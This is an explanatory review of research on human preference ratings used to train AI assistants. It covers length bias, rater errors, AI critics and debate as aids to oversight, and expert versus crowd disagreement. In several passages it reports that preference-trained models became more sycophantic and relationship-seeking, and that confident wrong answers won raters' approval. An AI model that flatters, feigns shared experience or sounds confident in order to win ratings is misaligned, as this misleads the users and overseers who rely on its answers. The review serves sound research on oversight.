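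The personalised version won 31.8% of the opening choices, the pooled version 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. After the full conversations, the pooled version beat the original in an estimated 58% of comparisons, and the personalised version beat it in 59%. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on other people's ratings, and adapting to the individual added little.

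The trained models also wrote longer first replies, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the prompted one. This was despite models in the 2023 study being told to stay under 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings. The table shows each trained version's advantage over the original before and after adjusting for length, as an odds ratio where 1 means no advantage.

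| Measure | Pooled, before | Pooled, after | Personalised, before | Personalised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening choice (odds ratio) | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Ranked first (odds ratio) | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Rating (points out of 100) | 4.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

The pooled version's advantage in the opening choice almost vanished. Its first replies were only 49 characters longer than the original's, but among replies with similar scores for content and tone, a reply 100 characters longer had 1.57 times the odds of winning the opening choice. At that rate, 49 characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25, which would account for most of the pooled version's observed odds ratio of 1.31.

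The opening choice gives the clearest evidence because the replies were finished before people reacted to them. By the end of a conversation, people may have written more to a model they like and received more text in return, so adjusting for length could remove too much of the advantage. Even after this adjustment, both trained versions kept a small but statistically significant lead in rankings and ratings.

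Before adjustment, the prompted model seemed worse than the original, with odds of 0.80 both in the opening choice and for coming first. After adjustment, the odds were 0.98 and 1.00, so its replies had apparently lost mainly because they were short.

### What else people rewarded

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score each model's replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. Specificity meant concrete content suited to the person rather than generic advice. Sycophancy meant flattery and too much agreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend, for instance by claiming to have shared the person's experiences. The trained versions scored higher than the other two models on all three, and higher scores on each trait were associated with higher ratings even among conversations of similar length.

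Multiplying the rise in each feature by its effect on ratings gives a rough idea of how much it contributed.

| Feature | Rise with training | Effect on rating per unit | Approximate contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length (hundreds of characters) | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

By this estimate, specificity contributed the most, and sycophancy and relationship-seeking together contributed nearly as much as length. The trained models were also slightly less willing to take a clear position, but this had no detectable effect on ratings. These contributions are approximate, because the traits often occur together and the calculation assumes that each one caused the higher ratings.

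Specific advice is often more useful than generic advice, so the first row probably includes some real improvement. But the scores didn't measure whether the details were true, and a model can easily invent details that suit the person. Flattery and claims of shared experience are harder to count as improvements, particularly when someone asks for advice on a personal problem. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may reward these traits in a short test even if they prove harmful over months of use, which the experiment didn't measure.

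The team also had GPT-4o simulate each participant and repeat the experiment. It predicted individuals' preferences poorly, but its choices favored longer conversations about as strongly as people's did. This makes Singhal and colleagues' reliance on simulated raters less worrying, although they used older models.

### When a longer answer is a better one

Adjusting for length treats extra words as if they had no value. That is reasonable for filler, but not for a necessary step in a proof or a warning about a drug. LMSYS notes that its own method, style control, has this problem, because a worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. If preference training teaches a model to include such explanations, style control could understate how much the model has improved.

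In PRISM-X, one extra point of specificity multiplied the odds of winning the opening choice by 1.57 before adjustment for length and by 1.28 after. Specific replies tend to be longer, so a regression can't fully determine whether people chose them for the detail or for the length. The adjusted results can also overstate the gain in quality, because they still include any votes that a model won through flattery.

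It therefore makes sense to report both figures. For the pooled version in PRISM-X, the gain was 4.3 points if all the extra length was worth having and about 2.5 if none of it was. The right figure depends on what the extra words contained. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote longer biographies after DPO, with more correct facts but also more false ones. A reader who wanted as many facts as possible might have welcomed the extra length, but one who needed to rely on every sentence would have been better off without it.

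Experiments that vary length directly would separate its effects better than adjusting for it afterwards. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes instead that evaluators state a length in the prompt, because many requests have no obvious right one. The paper also describes using DPO to train a Llama model to follow such limits, which lets users choose how much to read.

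## How well can raters tell good answers from bad ones?

Raters easily notice when an assistant refuses a request or answers the wrong question, but they miss many factual errors, and they miss more when the answer sounds confident. On questions of value, some ratings don't reflect a settled preference. AI tools can make raters more accurate, but they work best when they give raters evidence to check rather than a verdict.

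### Confident mistakes

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined which faults lower an answer's rating. One group of crowd workers checked 900 answers (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for ten kinds of error, and a second group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less.

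The raters were careful enough that when the team slipped in answers to a different prompt, they scored them below the proper answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false. Apparently, their bad impression of the whole answer affected their judgment of the facts.

The team then varied the tone by giving the models a hidden instruction to answer assertively, cautiously, in simple words or in complex language. Crowd workers looked for errors and could use Google or Wikipedia, though, judging by their pay, they typically spent under three minutes on a pair of answers. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

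| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers (%) | According to the researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Be assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Use simple words | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Use complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

Even if every error the crowd workers reported was real, they would have caught only about a fifth of the faulty answers written in the ordinary tone and under a tenth of the assertive ones, compared with more than half of the cautious ones. These shares are rough, because the researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind and were testing their own hypothesis, but the gap for assertive answers is too large to be explained by these limitations. Complex language made little difference to how many errors crowd workers reported.

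More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). That alone doesn't show that raters reward confidence, since better answers may also sound more confident. The tone experiment is stronger evidence, because raters reported fewer errors in the assertive answers even though the researchers found more.

### Good style, wrong content

Style can greatly improve how raters judge an answer, as tests of low-cost imitations of ChatGPT show. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

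Tests of knowledge gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The copies didn't improve on tests of coding or academic knowledge either. They had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy did so 81% of the time, up from 13%, and the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One copy answered a question about reinforcement-learning algorithms with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

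Some of this gap may come from the tests. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the answer key exactly, which could penalise a model that has learned to chat. The raters also judged general requests, many of which may not have depended on knowledge that the copies lacked. And the copies were better than LLaMA at following instructions. But the same model scored 27 after training on about 6,000 questions in the style of the test, so the test could detect a gain in knowledge. The copies learned by imitation, not from preferences, but raters who can't see the difference in knowledge would have the same trouble when choosing answers for preference training.

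Programmers should catch errors more easily, because they can run the code. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) asked 12 programmers, mostly students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with accepted human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The programmers could search the web and test code, but had only 20 minutes for about five questions. They rated the human answers more correct, by 4.41 to 3.21 on a five-point scale, and preferred them 65% of the time.

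Even so, they accepted 39% of the wrong answers as correct. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% contained errors. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so picking among its answers at random would have given about 63%. The sample is too small to show that errors made an answer more attractive, but there is no sign that the participants could pick out ChatGPT's correct answers.

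The participants said that thorough, readable explanations had led them to trust wrong answers. One said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Half blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching errors, but with only 12 people they were unlikely to find one. The answers came from the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, so the study is weak evidence of how often today's assistants are wrong.

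### Does a rating express a preference?

Nobody can look up whether a reply is supportive enough or a joke is too cruel, so developers treat ratings on such questions as evidence of what people value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings aren't good evidence of what people value, and they distinguish four kinds of response.

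A non-attitude is a rating from someone who has no view but answers because the task requires it. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their own answers months earlier. A constructed preference is a view the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording might have produced a different rating. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or a misreading of it. A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes, even if the rater hasn't fully worked them out.

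Researchers can test for such problems by asking raters to judge the same item again, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or checking whether ratings of related items are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. They found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical items. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

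The team classified 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine preference. The team had selected cases where the scores disagreed, so these figures don't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes.

The researchers checked the effect of rewording using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They judged three pairs of prompts to have the same meaning, but in 16.7% of cases a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers see this as a constructed preference, but the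 rater may have taken the second request for ordinary engineering.

Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistencies didn't cancel out. But the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who scores almost everything at 100 will look very consistent, so the filter may partly select for strictness. Removing the same number of raters at random would also change some verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

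Raters' scores also change over time, while their choices between two answers may stay the same. A rater might give an answer 50 one day and 80 the next, yet prefer it to the same alternative both times. Preference training mostly uses comparisons, so the inconsistency in these scores may overstate how unreliable raters are for this purpose.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't want developers to abandon ratings. They consider ratings a reasonable measure of preference when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, already have stable views about it, and are given a task that records those views without distorting them. They think comparisons between answers of clearly different quality plausibly meet these conditions.

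Consistency doesn't show that a rater can tell good answers from bad ones, however. Two raters can each be perfectly consistent while one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A rater who always trusts an assertive answer would also pass every repeat test while missing the same errors each time.

### People with an AI critic

If raters miss errors because checking is hard, a tool that points out possible errors should help. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found far more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tried the idea on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to write critiques.

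Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had changed, so when they rated critiques of the code, they could check whether each one had found the bug. Other contractors, from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT, reviewed code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique.

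The team also compared people alone, the critic alone, and both together on errors that ChatGPT itself had made and an earlier rater had noticed.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | False alarms and nitpicks | Preferred to a person's unaided review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as high as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

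People using CriticGPT often deleted its comments but seldom added their own. They helped mainly by removing reports of bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down "flawless" answers this severely only 6% of the time. Part of the difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. Raters may also have believed some critiques that described faults that weren't there.

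In the test closest to preference training, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques didn't significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect the bugs were too hard for the critic, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems at all. They didn't train an assistant on the assisted ratings, so the study can't show whether better reviews produce a better assistant.

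OpenAI said in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its rating process. It later described CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical deployment when presenting a newer code reviewer, which can run code and see the whole project.

### Showing evidence or a verdict

The kind of help matters as much as its accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, had crowd workers check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of about five ratings for each sentence raised this to 80.6%. If five raters made their errors independently, the majority would be right

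Σ (k = 3 to 5) C(5, k) · 0.751^k · 0.249^(5 − k) ≈ 90%

of the time. Here k is the number of raters who are right, and C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The much smaller actual gain suggests that raters tend to be wrong about the same sentences, so hiring more of them would fix only some of the errors.

An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the raters' verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

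They then tested nine ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences. The table compares two of these with giving no help, split by whether the AI's own verdict was right.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

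Raters who saw the AI's verdict followed it too readily, so the harm when it was wrong largely cancelled out the benefit when it was right. Search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Using raters with this help for the difficult sentences raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, individuals working without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep adapting the help as raters improve.

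*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports how often people, with and without AI help, agreed with a set of human-verified preference labels. On objective tasks, people without AI tools agreed with the labels 81% of the time, a model alone 75%, and people working with a model 87%. On subjective tasks, people with a model did hardly better than people alone (77% against 76%). Adding retrieved examples raised agreement to 93% on objective tasks and 84% on subjective ones. People also produced the reference labels, so these figures measure agreement and not necessarily correctness.

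Another approach is to show raters both sides of an argument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below chance partly because the team had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief. A single AI adviser, which argued for whichever statement the team assigned it, didn't improve accuracy.

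Jain and colleagues had also tried a debate and found no benefit, but they used it on sentences where the AI's own confidence was low, and their debate had one round of opposing arguments. Carro's team gave each side three turns and used a stronger model.

AI suggestions are riskier when there is no right answer to check them against. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested their effect on 410 people doing subjective labelling tasks. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and people adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate AI models, the models' scores went up.

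## Do domain experts and crowd workers prefer the same answers?

Domain experts and crowd workers usually prefer the same answer, but experts seem better at catching factual errors, and trained writers have different tastes in fiction from general readers. Developers who distrust crowd workers' ratings can pay experts instead, but experts disagree with each other so often that their ratings don't provide one correct set of labels.

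### Two groups rate the same pairs

Few preference datasets can show how domain experts and crowd workers differ, because most use one kind of rater or publish only combined scores. MultiPref, a public dataset from 2024, is an exception. Two crowd workers and two screened domain experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared how experts and crowd workers labeled pairs of answers. Each label either picked the better answer or called a tie. The main analysis covers the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the other disagreements one group picked a winner while the other called a tie.

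Some of this gap may have little to do with expertise. Jha ran the same comparison on MT-Bench, an older benchmark, between the people who created it and a group of recruited experts. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. Two knowledgeable groups therefore differed about as much as experts and crowd workers did on MultiPref. The datasets aren't directly comparable, but MultiPref alone can't show how often a second pair of experts would have contradicted the first, because too few experts rated each pair of answers.

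The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all MultiPref pairs. For those pairs, the "expert label" depends on the rule used to settle the split. The share of all pairs with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% under the rules Jha tried. The 9.2% figure doesn't depend on such a rule, but it excludes nearly three-quarters of the data.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why MultiPref's raters disagreed. Preferences diverged in about 39% of pairs, and the researchers sorted a sample of these by cause, allowing more than one per pair. The amount of detail contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements, formatting to 20%, and a prompt with more than one reasonable interpretation to another 20%. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Errors contributed to only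 14%, though the researchers may have missed some. They didn't separate experts from crowd workers, but subject knowledge won't settle most disagreements if they are about taste.

### Why the ranking didn't change

Expert and crowd labels rank MultiPref's six models in the same order. Two groups can disagree on individual comparisons and still produce the same ranking, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose crowd workers prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and experts pick the opposite winner in nine of the 100. If five of those nine switch from A to B and four from B to A, A still wins 59.

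Preference training uses the label on each pair, and in this example nine of the 100 labels would push the assistant in the opposite direction. How much harm this does depends on whether the reversals follow a pattern. If a share e of labels is reversed at random, an answer that experts would prefer with probability p is marked as preferred with probability

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

If crowd workers reverse the experts' choice at random 9% of the time, an answer that experts prefer 80% of the time would be preferred by crowd workers about 75% of the time, so a reward model would learn a slightly weaker version of the experts' preference. But if crowd workers repeatedly miss the same kind of error, the reward model can learn not to penalize it. Jha expects the choice of raters to make reward models worse but didn't train any to test this.

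The stable ranking was also partly luck. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that this pair had a 38% chance of swapping places. On a longer leaderboard, more models are this close together. If K models are evenly spaced, g points apart, the chance that at least one neighbouring pair swaps is roughly

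1 − Φ(g / 2.6)^(K − 1)

Here 2.6 is the standard deviation, in points, of how much the gap between two models changes when the raters change, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Jha spread different numbers of models over the range of win rates in MultiPref. The chance of at least one swap was 28% with six models, 86% with ten, and over 99.9% with twenty.

These probabilities are rough. If one pair has a 38% chance of swapping, the chance of any swap on the same leaderboard must be at least 38%, not 28%, so assuming even spacing probably understates the risk for the real six models. Jha also estimated the figure of 2.6 from only those six models. Even so, the identical rankings are poor evidence that a leaderboard with dozens of models would look the same whoever rated the answers.

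### Short and correct or long and wrong

MultiPref doesn't show which group was right when they disagreed. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this problem by planting errors in the answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, number of factual errors and quality of the English, then checked and edited the answers. One answer with major errors recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

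A total of 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs. So did 20 people whom the researchers call experts. These had a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no special knowledge of the topics, so "graduates" is a better description. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which A's expected score against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

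R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Kind of answer | Rating from crowd workers | Rating from graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| No factual errors but poor grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

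By these ratings, a long answer with major errors would score 58% against a short correct one among crowd workers, but 31% among graduates. Crowd workers also rated answers with major factual errors about the same as answers with poor grammar, while graduates penalised the factual errors far more.

Asking the crowd workers to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language didn't help them much in spotting errors. They rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955. That eight-point difference corresponds to an expected score of 51% for the correct answers, where 50% would mean no preference.

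The graduates may have done better because they took more care. The questions needed no specialist knowledge, and someone without medical training could question ten cups of coffee a day. Graduates spent about two minutes on each comparison, while crowd workers could submit after 20 seconds. The graduates' ratings are also less precise, because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. The study is good evidence that hurried crowd workers miss obvious errors, but it can't show how much specialist knowledge would add.

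### Medical answers

The difference in knowledge between the two groups is clearer in medicine. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 30 questions from a public medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right degree of urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and about equally.

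However, the two groups answered different questions. Laypeople rated how easy each answer was to understand and to act on, and how much they trusted it. Similar ratings for clarity aren't a mistake, because three models can be equally clear and still differ in accuracy. Similar ratings for trust are more worrying, because trust should depend on accuracy. Claude's answers also had a 300-token limit, which may have lowered its scores for completeness.

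In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three specialists in inflammatory bowel disease and three patients compare the accuracy and completeness of 263 answers from a book, mostly written by specialists, and answers from the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete. The specialists rated the book's answers as more accurate, while the patients rated ChatGPT's as more accurate.

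This is the sharpest disagreement among the medical studies, but it comes from only six people. The evidence for the specialists' preference was statistically weak (p = 0.02, before any correction for multiple tests). All three specialists co-wrote the study, and the book drew on cases from a hospital where one of them worked. The raters weren't told which answer was which, but two said they had come to recognise the different styles.

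*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used many more lay raters. The team took questions that doctors had already answered on an online health service and generated new answers with GPT-3. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers, which the team sorted into high- and low-accuracy groups. In the main experiment, 96 laypeople rated a random selection of answers without knowing who had written each one.

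| Measure | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople who considered the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |

Laypeople rated the low-accuracy AI answers slightly higher than the doctors' answers on all three measures, though the differences weren't statistically significant. They also said they were about as likely to follow the low-accuracy AI advice as the doctors'. All three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words, so length doesn't explain these results, but participants found the AI answers easier to understand.

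The physicians' accuracy labels are less reliable than they look, though, because the physicians knew that the answers came from an AI. When three of the four also rated the doctors' answers, they scored the AI well below the doctors for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference on any of the three measures. The original physicians may therefore have labelled some answers "low accuracy" partly because they knew an AI wrote them. The two tests used different physicians, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the source, but it is a good reason to hide the source from experts as well as laypeople.

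In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated physicians' and a chatbot's replies to messages from people with cancer. When the messages concerned patient education, there was no significant difference in trust between the two. When they concerned medical decisions, the panel found 49% of the chatbot's replies slightly trustworthy at best, compared with 7% of the physicians'. Apparently, laypeople can distinguish a chatbot's answers from physicians' on some kinds of medical question, and the type of question matters as much as the type of rater.

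### Fiction

Fiction has no answer key that could show which group is right. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers trained in creative writing compete against three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

When the models worked from instructions and examples in the prompt, the experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases, while the lay judges preferred the AI's. After the team fine-tuned models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing in 62% of cases, and the lay judges still preferred it. The fine-tuning taught the models to imitate books, so the result isn't evidence about preference training. But it shows that the experts weren't simply hostile to AI writing, because they preferred it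 when the passages were better.

Some difference between trained writers and general readers remained. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) estimates that trained writers would prefer a fine-tuned model's passage to a human writer's on quality 58% of the time, and general readers 70% of the time. On faithfulness to the author's style, the figures were 74% and 80%.

Whether a developer should follow the experts' taste depends on who will read the text. A bedtime story may only need to please general readers, but a novelist seeking help with a manuscript would want to know about clichés or a false voice that only a trained reader might notice. A single reward model trained on the average of both groups' ratings could work poorly for both uses.

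### Are experts the better judges?

Domain experts and crowd workers probably do prefer the same answers when it comes to factual accuracy. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 questions in their own field and explained their choices. One dietitian objected to an answer that played down the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told a person what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. When such advice sounds reasonable, it takes training to see what is wrong with it.

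But the experts agreed with each other only 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in psychology, where random choices would agree half the time. Larger studies show similar disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Each physician decided whether an answer met a specific criterion, such as handling an emergency properly. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

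That may seem a low rate, but physicians marked the criteria as met 77% of the time. Two physicians who ticked "met" at random at that rate would agree in

0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65%

of cases, so the actual agreement of roughly 77% is only moderately better than chance. A few unusually strict or lenient physicians can't explain the disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points. Physicians also didn't seem to disagree less within their own specialty, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had judged, so this was a weak test.

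Writing clearer, more complete questions might reduce disagreement more than finding better raters. When a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high as when it had no such uncertainty. When the medical facts themselves were uncertain, the odds were about the same as usual (1.01 times). A physician can't easily judge advice about a drug without knowing what else the patient takes, but two physicians can agree that the evidence on a treatment is mixed. Still, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest was specific to each case in ways the researchers couldn't predict.

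Experts can also change their minds. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and market size. When they scored some of the proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. These percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so the sample may have been very small, and a one-point change doesn't necessarily alter which of two proposals an expert prefers. Still, the result suggests that one expert's score shouldn't be treated as a fixed standard.

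Expertise doesn't reliably stop raters from favoring long answers. When Wu and Aji's graduates judged helpfulness alone, they gave long correct answers a rating of 1208 and short ones 979. The crowd workers' ratings were much closer, at 1045 and 983. But the dietitians and psychologists often preferred short, plain answers, because too much information can confuse or worry a client. They still valued detail when it taught the client something useful, such as why each food was in a meal plan. Their experience with clients may have made them better judges of when an answer is too long.

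Other experts may misjudge what a layperson can use. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. This was a correlation across only 30 questions, and the researchers found no such conflict for Gemini, whose more accurate answers also earned more trust from laypeople. Accurate advice does little good if the patient can't understand it, so it would make sense to have physicians judge whether the advice is correct and patients judge whether it is clear, rather than ask either group for one overall preference.

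### Training on expert labels

Better labels should in principle produce better assistants, but the evidence from these studies is indirect. Part of it comes from language models used as judges. Szymanski and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices matched those of lay users 80% of the time in both dietetics and psychology, but matched those of experts only 64% of the time in dietetics and 60% in psychology. Each field had 25 questions, so the gap is four or five questions. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with experts by four points and lowered its agreement with lay users by the same amount.

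Jha found the same tendency on a much larger set. Three open models agreed with MultiPref's crowd labels more often than with its expert labels, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Both studies suggest that the AI judges may have learned lay preferences by training on ordinary raters' choices. Neither tested this, and Jha had no information about the three models' preference data. Whatever the cause, developers who replace human raters with an AI judge may get labels closer to a crowd worker's than to a specialist's.

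A model can learn to imitate an expert to some extent. Lin, Hirota and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a small number of scores from each of their nine specialists, then tested how often it gave exactly the same score as that person on new proposals. Fine-tuning improved accuracy in every case, but by very different amounts. Accuracy rose from 9.4% to 45.9% for one specialist, but only from 33.8% to 34.2% for another. Every fine-tuned model matched its specialist's scores less than half the time.

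In a separate experiment, Lin, Hirota and colleagues also tried to give the model the experts' reasoning. They edited its internal parameters using a description of each expert's background, then added the criteria the expert said they used. Adding the criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The researchers suggest that experts can't put everything they know into words, and that criteria written down after the scoring may not describe how the experts decided. The editing method or the model's small size could also explain the result, so written criteria may still be useful to human raters or stronger models.

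Developers commonly combine expert labels by majority vote, which hides disagreement among the experts. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model this way on HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five raters per pair of answers. The model scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart on a five-point scale when the raters had agreed on a winner, and still 1.22 points apart when they had been divided. An assistant trained on those rewards would learn a strong preference even where the raters disagreed. Training a reward model to predict the spread of opinions, rather than a single score, made it better at recognising divided cases.

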